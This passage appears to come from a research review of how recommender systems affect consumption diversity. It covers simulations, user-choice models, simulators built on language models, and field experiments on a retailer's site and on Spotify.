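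Differences in measurement also make the simulations' results hard to compare. Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulations of narrowing, including those by Mansoury and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, and found that each measured something different. Chaney and colleagues compared pairs of users, for instance, while Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar mainly measured the distance between the items a single user consumed one after another. The models also contain different users, so a reader can't tell whether their conclusions conflict because of the users or because of the measures. When Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar used a measure of overlap like that of Chaney and colleagues, they too found that recommendations made users more alike. Winecoff and colleagues recommend that every simulation report a few shared measures, even if it also introduces new ones.

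Chaney also proposes standard choice models from economics and marketing. In one, called satisficing, a user goes through a list and takes the first item that is good enough. This seems realistic for a long catalogue, but it makes the result depend on where the modeller sets the threshold. Users take whatever is at the top if nearly everything is good enough, and ignore the recommender if hardly anything is. Chaney objects to comparing recommenders with an ideal system, a comparison made in the earlier study by Chaney and colleagues.

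A simple model can support the claim that retraining can concentrate consumption, but it can't show that consumption on a particular service will become 10% more concentrated, or that a correction will work there. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) likewise cautions that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee the same in practice, though simulations can reveal problems before a system reaches users. Claims about particular services require simulated users whose behaviour matches data.

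### Fitting users to data

In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh and colleagues compared 14 models of how users choose, using film ratings from 2,461 MovieLens users. They trained five recommenders on the ratings from 2008, then simulated the next two years in monthly rounds. Each month, users received ten recommendations. In some models they chose the top two films, in some they chose two at random, and in some they were more likely to choose higher-ranked films.

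Ungruh and colleagues mainly measure how closely the mix of genres in a user's simulated history matches the mix in the real one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With the recommender ItemKNN, none of the 14 user models fitted best for more than 25.8% of users. They therefore built a "mosaic" in which each user follows whichever model had fitted that person best with ItemKNN, and tested it with the other four recommenders.

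| Recommender | Best single choice model | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Most popular | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| RP3β | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| EASEr (a linear model) | 0.873 | 0.875 |

The gains are very small, and the mosaic had an advantage because it was fitted to the same two years on which it was scored. The scores are high even when the recommendations are random, probably because the simulated and real histories begin with the same real ratings from before the simulation.

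That overlap may also favour models in which users watch very little. In the best single model, users choose the film at position r in the list with probability e^(−1.4r). If they decide on each film separately, they choose about one film every three months, whereas the real users rated about two a month. In the worst-fitting model, they choose more than three a month. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of choices affects their measures. Their results show that no single model suits everyone, but are weak evidence that the mosaic describes people's choices better.

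The study did not measure aggregate diversity, so whether differences between users affect it is a separate question. In the two-product model, they do if users' reliance on recommendations is related to their taste. Suppose half the customers would choose white 90% of the time on their own and the other half 50% of the time, half of all purchases follow the recommendation, and white takes the permanent lead. If all customers follow the recommendation equally often, white ends up with 85% of sales. If only the customers who strongly prefer white follow it, white gets 75%, because they would usually have bought white anyway. If only the undecided customers follow it, white gets 95%. Average taste and the average adoption rate are the same in all three cases. If reliance were unrelated to taste, one average user would be enough to calculate white's share.

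### Predicting each person or predicting the total

A simulation can reproduce the overall spread of consumption without predicting individual choices well. Hazrati and Ricci showed this in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users’ Interactions with Recommender Systems*, using records from an online shop selling sports and health products. The records contain 250,000 full lists of 12 recommendations shown to 935 customers, so the researchers knew what customers had turned down as well as what they clicked.

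The researchers trained two choice models on earlier records and used them to simulate the clicks of the following five months. One was the exponential formula, with an added option to choose nothing. The other was CatBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. CatBoost predicted individual choices better, with a precision of 0.16 against 0.11. But its simulated customers concentrated their clicks far too much, and the resulting Gini coefficient differed from the real one by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.007 for the exponential formula.

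A model can predict individual choices better yet reproduce aggregate diversity less accurately. Suppose each of 100 people has a 40% chance of choosing a hit and a 10% chance of choosing each of six other items. A model that always predicts the most likely choice is right 40% of the time, but it assigns every choice to the hit, which gives a Gini of 0.86. A model that draws at random from the correct probabilities is right 22% of the time, but it reproduces the real Gini of 0.26. Hazrati and Ricci likewise suggest that the exponential formula did better on diversity because of its randomness.

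This is encouraging for the many simulations that use such a formula, with some qualifications. The simulated customers always saw the lists that real customers had seen, so the test covers how people choose from a list but not the whole feedback loop. Hazrati and Ricci also calculated some user and item descriptions from the entire dataset, which gave both models a little information about the months they were predicting. They don't know whether a choice model trained under one recommender would still work under another. That matters a great deal because a simulation has to predict what people would do with a different recommender or with none.

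The shop's customers clicked on none of the recommendations in 95% of cases. If a simulation of this shop made users choose from every list, it would add about 20 choices influenced by recommendations to the training data for every one in the real records. Some customers may not have noticed the list, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how often people reject recommendations they have considered.

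### Whether a fitted user stays accurate

In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) followed 1,262 Last.fm listeners, aged 12 to 25 at the start, to see how long a user model continues to fit well. They trained recommenders on six months of listening, fitted a choice model to each person's listening over the next six, and ran the simulation for four more years. The choice model favours genres that a person has heard often or recently, and one setting determines which counts for more.

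The match between simulated and real genres declined for listeners of all ages, mostly in the first two years. For those who started at 13, it fell from 0.684 in the first month to 0.578 a year later and 0.497 by age 17. Alternative music's share of the new artists these teenagers listened to fell from 17.1% at first to 12.9% by the end, but stayed at about 21% in the simulation. Within a year, the real teenagers also went from discovering 13.9 new artists a month to 7.8, while the simulated ones continued to discover nearly 19.

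Fitting the setting to each person did not solve the problem. During the six months used for fitting, the individual models matched real listening about as well as the best single setting for everyone (0.604 against 0.610 with one recommender, and 0.625 against 0.624 with the other), although their match declined more slowly over that period.

A population's total listening could still be more predictable than each member's. If some teenagers move from rock to electronic music and just as many move the other way, the genre totals stay the same. However, Ungruh and colleagues compared genres for each person and did not calculate how listening was spread over artists. Their results cast doubt on what long simulations imply about individuals, particularly young ones, but do not show that forecasts of aggregate diversity fail as quickly.

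### Language models as users

Users simulated with language models might avoid some of these limits, because they can react to a new product from its description and revise their interests without a formula. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, each agent has a profile and a memory of its recent choices and the reasons for them. Every few cycles, the language model reviews the agent's whole history and updates the profile.

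Studies that compare such agents with people show that the agents are improving. *AlignUSER* (2026) gives figures for several simulators of online shoppers. Real shoppers viewed 5.3 pages per session on average.

| Simulator | Pages per session | Gap from the human purchase rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.4 | 22.8 |
| RecAgent | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| Agent4Rec | 4.0 | 12.1 |
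| SimUSER | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| AlignUSER | 5.1 | 2.5 |

A simulator could match both averages even if its agents bought different things from real users. *SimUSER* (2025) tested agents' choices more directly by giving each of 1,000 agents 20 items and asking which ones the corresponding person had used. SimUSER's agents did better than those of RecAgent and Agent4Rec. But Hazrati and Ricci's results show that success at this task doesn't guarantee a realistic spread of choices across the catalogue.

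How simulated users treat popular and niche items is a particular concern. SimUSER's tests found that Agent4Rec rated films less accurately partly because its language model produced made-up details about unfamiliar niche items. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) says that simulators for systems that recommend through conversation commonly accept too many recommendations and mention well-known items too often. To counter the second bias, it penalises simulators that rely too much on IMDb's 250 top-rated films.

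Agents may also keep consuming when a person would stop. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that agents described as highly active kept taking items that didn't suit them on later pages of recommendations. A recommender trained on the agents' data predicted real behaviour better when the agents had to leave once a page no longer matched their taste.

Similar problems appear when language models play the customers of an AI assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulators' feedback was uniformly positive, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer in a widely used test of such assistants can't decline the goal. Neither paper tests recommenders, but an agent that is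 reluctant to say no would raise the adoption rate in any simulation.

Agents with different profiles may still vary less than people do if one language model makes all their decisions. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents built from the same model saw recommendations that reflected the group's earlier choices, and they tended to follow one another, even without any retraining. The experiment did not mix agents with people, so it doesn't show whether people would have herded less.

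Simulated users that accept too many recommendations, favour famous items or have overly similar tastes would tend to make consumption look more concentrated, or users more alike, than they really are. A comparison between two recommenders might still be sound if these biases affected both equally. But simulated users that favour famous films would probably accept more recommendations from a system that shows famous films than from one that shows obscure films, which would exaggerate the difference between the two systems.

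Agents may behave more like real users if their circumstances are more realistic. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) placed agents in a simulated daily life and found that they matched human preferences and behaviour more closely. It also compared their responses with past experiments on real food recommendations. For aggregate diversity, a useful test would be to show a population of agents the same lists that real customers saw and compare the Gini coefficient of the agents' choices with that of the customers' choices.

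## What do field experiments and platform data show?

Simulations predict that a collaborative filter concentrates sales compared with having no recommendations. The closest test with real shoppers is *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017; journal version 2019), which analyses an experiment on the Canadian website of one of the five largest retailers in North America. For two weeks in August 2013, about 10% of visitors saw a panel of products often bought with the one on the page, another 10% saw products often viewed with it, and the rest saw no panel. The experiment covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products, but only 16,774 visitors bought anything.

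Both kinds of recommendation raised the Gini coefficients of product views and purchases. Lee and Hosanagar calculated their main figures across subcategories, such as speakers and desktop computers. They report that the rise was larger across individual products, so the result avoids the ambiguity of the Amazon simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, which covered only categories.

| Share of purchases going to | No recommendations | Purchase-based recommendations |
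|---|---|---|
| The most popular subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| The top five subcategories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| The top quarter of subcategories | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| The top half of subcategories | 96.1% | 96.8% |

The difference in the last row may be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant.

The retailer sorts its products into 16 broad categories. Purchase-based recommendations raised the Gini coefficient in 15 of them, and the average change across all 16 was 0.07. View-based recommendations raised it in 12, with an average change of 0.04. The standard filter in Fleder and Hosanagar's main simulation raised it by 0.09, which is surprisingly close for a model with only 50 products.

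These category figures are noisy, however, because only about 2,000 people in each recommendation group bought anything. Only seven of the increases with purchase-based recommendations and four with view-based ones were statistically significant, although none of the decreases were. A smaller group can also have a higher Gini coefficient just because it makes fewer purchases, which leaves more subcategories with no sales, and the control group had more than six times as many buyers as either recommendation group. Lee and Hosanagar got similar results when they repeated their analysis with equal numbers of users in each group. But they don't say whether their category figures include this adjustment, so 0.07 may be an overestimate.

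### Did individual shoppers branch out?

Individual diversity showed no consistent change. Two weeks was probably too short to detect one, because most buyers bought only one item, and a single purchase gives nearly the highest possible individual Gini whatever the item is.

Films were an exception. Shoppers who saw recommendations bought from a wider range of genres, but total film sales became more concentrated, as in the diversity paradox. With purchase-based recommendations, the top genre was comedy, and its share of film sales was 11 percentage points larger than the share held by action, the top genre in the control group.

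Lee and Hosanagar explain that people explored more, but in the same direction. As evidence, they report that buyers of the most popular subcategory bought, between them, from 61 other subcategories with purchase-based recommendations and 43 without. Part of this increase is probably because the top subcategory had a larger share of purchases, and a larger group of buyers will together have bought from more subcategories. The result for films is better evidence for the paradox because it is based on each person's own purchases.

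Lee and Hosanagar also conclude that niche products sold more in absolute terms, even though their market share fell. This seems to conflict with their other figures. People in the purchase-based group bought about 5% more items on average, but the share of purchases outside the top quarter of subcategories fell from 18.5% to 16%, which implies that sales of the less popular subcategories fell by about 9%. The two calculations may cover different products, but it is not safe to assume that small sellers gained.

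### Personal recommendations instead of popular ones

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) tested personalized podcast recommendations on Spotify, which would otherwise have recommended popular podcasts. The experiment included 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, they all saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. A neural network chose the treatment group's podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

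In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, replacing a bestseller list with a personalised filter made sales less concentrated. The same happened on Spotify.

| Measure | Popular podcasts | Personal recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Users who played a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Gini coefficient of plays, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| Gini coefficient of follows, top 200 podcasts | 0.588 | 0.450 |
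| Individual diversity among listeners (entropy over categories) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Differences between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 |

Personalisation narrowed each listener's choices but increased aggregate diversity, the reverse of the diversity paradox. Total listening could spread out because listeners differed more from one another. Anwar and colleagues would call this a stronger filter bubble.

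The fall in individual diversity is less certain than the fall in the Gini coefficient. Holtz and colleagues sorted podcasts into 13 categories using tags supplied by the podcasts' creators, and divided each play equally among a podcast's tags. One play of a podcast with four tags gives a listener an entropy of 1.39, compared with 0 for a podcast with one tag. Listeners averaged only about one and a half plays, so much of the measured variety may come from tags. If popular podcasts have more tags, the control group would appear to have broader tastes even if its listeners played no more podcasts than the treatment group. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference comes from differences in tagging.

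The result also depends on which users the analysis includes. Across everyone in the experiment, personalisation increased average entropy by 21%, because people who never played a podcast count as zero and more people in the treatment group played one. Among people who would have played a podcast with or without personalisation, Holtz and colleagues estimated that entropy fell by about 11%. This estimate assumes that age, gender and account age are enough to explain who becomes a listener.

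To measure differences between listeners, they compared each person's mix of categories with the average mix, then averaged (1 − cos θ)² across listeners, where θ is the angle between the two mixes treated as vectors. With 13 categories, this average can't exceed about 0.52, so the reported values of 0.710 and 0.753 must come from a different calculation. The direction of the change is probably more reliable than its size.

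Everyone in the experiment saw recommendations, so the results don't show whether personal recommendations spread listening more widely than no recommendations would. They are therefore compatible with Lee and Hosanagar's results. The experiments also differ in their recommender systems. Spotify's system drew on people's music listening, so its choices depended less directly on which podcasts were already popular.

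Personal recommendations also raised the number of users who played podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their own library, by about 13%. Holtz and colleagues describe a similar effect in an experiment by Claussen and colleagues on a news site, where personalisation narrowed what individuals read, even in sections that were not personalised. Simulations may therefore miss part of a recommender's influence if they treat choices outside the recommendation list as independent of it.

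### When listeners choose whether to use recommendations

Studies without random assignment can use much larger datasets. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users over four weeks in July 2019. They represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, with similar lists for songs that often appear in the same playlists, and measured how close each user's songs were to that user's average. By this measure, playing a funk song and a Gregorian chant is more diverse than playing two Beatles songs, whereas a Gini coefficient would be the same for both.

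One study compared music that users had chosen themselves, such as through search or their own collections, with music from radio stations and personalised or curated playlists. For nearly every user, the self-chosen music was more varied. People whose listening had become more varied over the previous year had also tended to shift towards choosing music themselves.

This doesn't show that recommendations narrowed anyone's listening, because users chose when to use them. Someone might search for all kinds of music during the day, then put on a radio station at dinner to keep the same mood. Without the station, they might play similar music from their own collection, and their overall diversity would be unchanged. Anderson and colleagues discuss this possibility and do not claim to have found a causal effect.

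The two kinds of listening are also hard to separate. The programmed group includes playlists made by human editors, and if someone discovers a song through a recommendation and saves it, later plays from their collection count as their own choice. The comparison could therefore understate how much recommendations widen or narrow what people listen to.

Porcaro and colleagues describe a smaller study by Nguyen and colleagues on film recommendations, which found the opposite association. Users who took recommendations consumed more diverse content than those who did not. Self-selection could explain this result too, since people who want to explore may be more willing to accept suggestions. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues compared different people, while the other study compared different kinds of listening by the same person.

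In the two Spotify studies, Holtz and colleagues found a difference in listening diversity between two groups over two weeks, with recommendations that stayed the same throughout, and Anderson and colleagues found an association between recommendations and lower diversity that could have other causes. Barlacchi and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that recommendations reduce listening diversity over time, but neither shows this. Nor does either study show that individual diversity keeps falling as a recommender retrains, as the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues predicts.

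### Other evidence that recommendations spread demand

Lee and Hosanagar list several earlier studies that found recommendations spread demand across more items. Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan used data from Amazon's web pages and concluded that recommendations shift demand towards niche items. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about video views on YouTube. Hosanagar and colleagues analysed past consumption records and found that content-based recommendations increased both aggregate diversity and the overlap between users.

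These studies describe real demand, so they deserve as much attention as simulations that predict concentration. But the Amazon and YouTube studies did not randomly assign people to see recommendations. A niche book linked from a popular one may sell well because of the link, or because the same readers would have bought both anyway.

Comparisons between sales channels have a similar problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an apparel retailer's online sales were more diverse than its catalogue sales, even though both channels offered the same products. This rules out a wider product range as the cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations, because online shoppers could also use search. Lee and Hosanagar also point out that the retailer did not use collaborative filtering.

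Links between products also show why the same kind of recommender can concentrate demand in one shop and spread it in another. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) describes a study by Kumar and Hosanagar in which a link from one product's page to a substitute raised the substitute's sales by 24.5%. The product whose page carried the link got 7% more views, but its sales per view fell by 8.5%, so its total sales would have fallen by about 2%.

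Suppose a popular shirt sells 100 units a week and a niche shirt sells 20. The table applies these percentages to a link in each direction.

| Link | Popular shirt's sales | Niche shirt's sales | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0.33 |
| From the niche shirt's page to the popular shirt | 124.5 | 19.6 | 0.36 |
| From the popular shirt's page to the niche shirt | 97.9 | 24.9 | 0.30 |

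In reality, a link from a popular page would probably have a larger effect, because more people would see it. The overall result therefore depends on how many popular pages link to niche products, which varies between systems. A collaborative filter needs enough shared purchases to create a link, so it may link popular products mostly to one another.

### What people do without recommendations

Simulations also depend on assumptions about what people would do if they didn't follow a recommendation. Wan and colleagues tested this on the website of a US retailer with more than 35,000 products. They randomly assigned visitors to see or not see four recommended products on each product page. The recommender was a collaborative filter based on which products people had viewed and bought together.

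Wan and colleagues found that visitors who saw recommendations were more likely to buy something, and that they bought cheaper products that seemed to suit them better. For each additional recommended product they looked at, visitors viewed 0.65 fewer category pages and 0.12 fewer pages of search results, so recommendations mostly replaced browsing by category. Wan and colleagues did not measure aggregate diversity, but this change could make sales more diverse if the category pages listed bestsellers first, or less diverse if they listed products in random order.

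The study's measure of how well a product suited a visitor also partly depends on the recommender, because it uses the system's own similarity scores, which combine how often people viewed and bought two products together. A popular product can score highly because many people look at it, so some of the apparent improvement in fit might be a move towards popular products. The finding that people paid less doesn't have this problem.

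In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 555,800 customers of a large online shop, in which they varied the relevance of the home page recommendations. They found that customers used search significantly more when the recommendations were less relevant.

In simulations with a fixed adoption rate, users follow recommendations just as often when the recommender gets worse. If real users turn to search when this happens, a system that keeps recommending popular products that don't suit them will gradually lose influence, and the choices they make through search will give it better data. This could slow the loss of diversity that simulations predict. It wouldn't necessarily increase diversity, though, since people might all search for the same famous products.

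*Recommendation technologies and consumption diversity* (Yi, Kim and Ju, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants shopped online with or without recommendations. Those with recommendations looked at more diverse products but chose less diverse ones. A platform that measures diversity by clicks could therefore conclude that its recommender broadens demand even as purchases become less diverse. In Lee and Hosanagar's retail experiment, however, product views and purchases both became more concentrated in aggregate, so the difference between looking and buying may depend on the setting.

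### Do the effects last?

Some simulations, such as the model by Jiang and colleagues, assume that recommendations change what people like. Porcaro and colleagues tested something similar with 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who had little interest in electronic music. The participants spent four weeks without recommendations, four weeks listening to a mix every weekday, and another four weeks without recommendations. One randomly assigned group heard highly varied electronic music, and the other heard a less varied selection.

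Porcaro and colleagues conclude that exposure to particular levels of diversity may have long-term effects on attitudes. In their study, diverse recommendations helped make people more open to one music genre and more curious about it, which supports the assumption that repeated recommendations can change tastes. But the recommendations did not adapt to participants' choices, and participants were paid, so they may have listened to music they would have skipped at home. The study also covered attitudes towards only that genre, and greater openness to it could make listening across a population either more diverse or more alike.

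After Spotify removed the row of podcasts at the end of the two weeks, the differences between the groups quickly shrank or disappeared. At least in this case, people mostly returned to what they would have done anyway once the personalisation stopped. But their exposure had been brief, because the row lasted at most two weeks and disappeared for each user as soon as they played or followed a podcast. Someone who has used a personalised service every day for five years may not change back so easily.

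The later months of data are less informative. In late May, Spotify introduced the personalised row for all users, including the former control group, though in a less prominent position. The two groups then had the same recommendations, so they could have become more alike even if the original effect would otherwise have lasted.

### Why a two-week experiment can't test the feedback loop

An experiment can measure how recommendations immediately affect people's choices but miss the effects of repeatedly retraining the system on those choices. In the simulation by Weng and colleagues, retraining left more and more venues without visitors over three years. Neither of the two large experiments could have detected such a trend, because Spotify did not update its recommendations during its experiment and the retailer's test lasted only two weeks.

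The retailer retrained its recommenders every three days, but mostly on data from people the recommendations hadn't influenced. The training data came from the whole website and began 60 days before the experiment. The purchase-based group made about 12.5% of purchases during the two weeks. If sales were steady, no more than about 3% of the purchases in the training data came from that group, even at the end of the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that collaborative filtering can concentrate sales almost immediately, but gives little evidence about whether the effect grows.

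Training on data from the control group can also hide outcomes that would occur if everyone used the recommender. In Fleder and Hosanagar's model of two products, white and black, suppose customers would choose white 70% of the time on their own but follow recommendations half the time when they see them. If everyone sees recommendations from the start, black gains a permanent lead through chance early sales in about 27% of markets, and ends up with 65% of sales in those markets.

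Now suppose only 10% of customers see recommendations, but the shop counts everyone's purchases when deciding what to recommend. Even while the shop recommends black, white gets 66.5% of all sales, because most customers never see the recommendation. White therefore soon takes the lead and keeps it. In the test, white then makes up 85% of sales in the treatment group and 70% in the control group. This would look like a simple boost for the more popular product, with no sign that a full launch could have made black the best seller.

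Sharing data can affect the control group too. If the control group's older recommender retrains on everyone's purchases, it will start recommending products that the new recommender has made more popular. Purchases in both groups will become more concentrated, and the difference between the groups will understate the new system's effect. A company could avoid this by training each group's model only on that group's data, but both models would then have less to learn from, and people could still influence friends in the other group.

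Running the experiment for longer creates practical problems. Lee and Hosanagar wanted more purchases per person to measure individual diversity, but the retailer couldn't extend the test. A company that finds a profitable recommender has little reason to keep it from the control group for a year, as Spotify's launch in late May illustrates. People may also use several devices or delete the browser data that identifies them, so more of them would see both versions during a long test.

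### Why long-term platform data don't settle it either

Platforms have years of records that cover their whole catalogues, but many things change in that time. The Gini coefficient could rise because of retraining, a marketing campaign, a hit film, or thousands of new songs that nobody has played yet, and it could fall because new customers have different tastes. In a year-to-year comparison, the effects of these changes can be larger than the effect of the recommender. They are less of a problem in a randomised experiment, because both groups usually face the same catalogue and advertising.

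According to Anderson and colleagues, Datta and colleagues studied listening across several services and found that people who took up streaming listened to more music and to a greater variety of it. They might have broadened their listening even without recommendations, because subscribers can try another song at no extra charge.

The users in the data also change, because some leave the platform. Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users with narrow listening habits were more likely to leave. Among the least active users, those with the narrowest habits left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above it for those with the most varied habits. If narrow listeners leave, the average individual diversity of the remaining users rises even though nobody has changed what they play.

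In an invented example, a service starts with 100 listeners who each play two genres and 100 who each play six, for an average of four. A year later, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second have left. The average among those who remain is (60 × 2 + 90 × 6)/150, or 4.4 genres. If the remaining listeners had also each dropped a quarter of a genre on average, the service's average would still have risen from 4 to 4.15. Following the same people over time avoids mistaking this rise for broader listening, but it leaves out those who quit, whom the recommender may have served worst.

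Outside researchers often can't make such corrections because they have limited access to companies' data. Even full records of purchases or plays aren't enough. Researchers also need to know what the system showed each person, when it was retrained and on whose data. Otherwise they can't tell whether the recommender made an item popular or recommended it because it was already popular.
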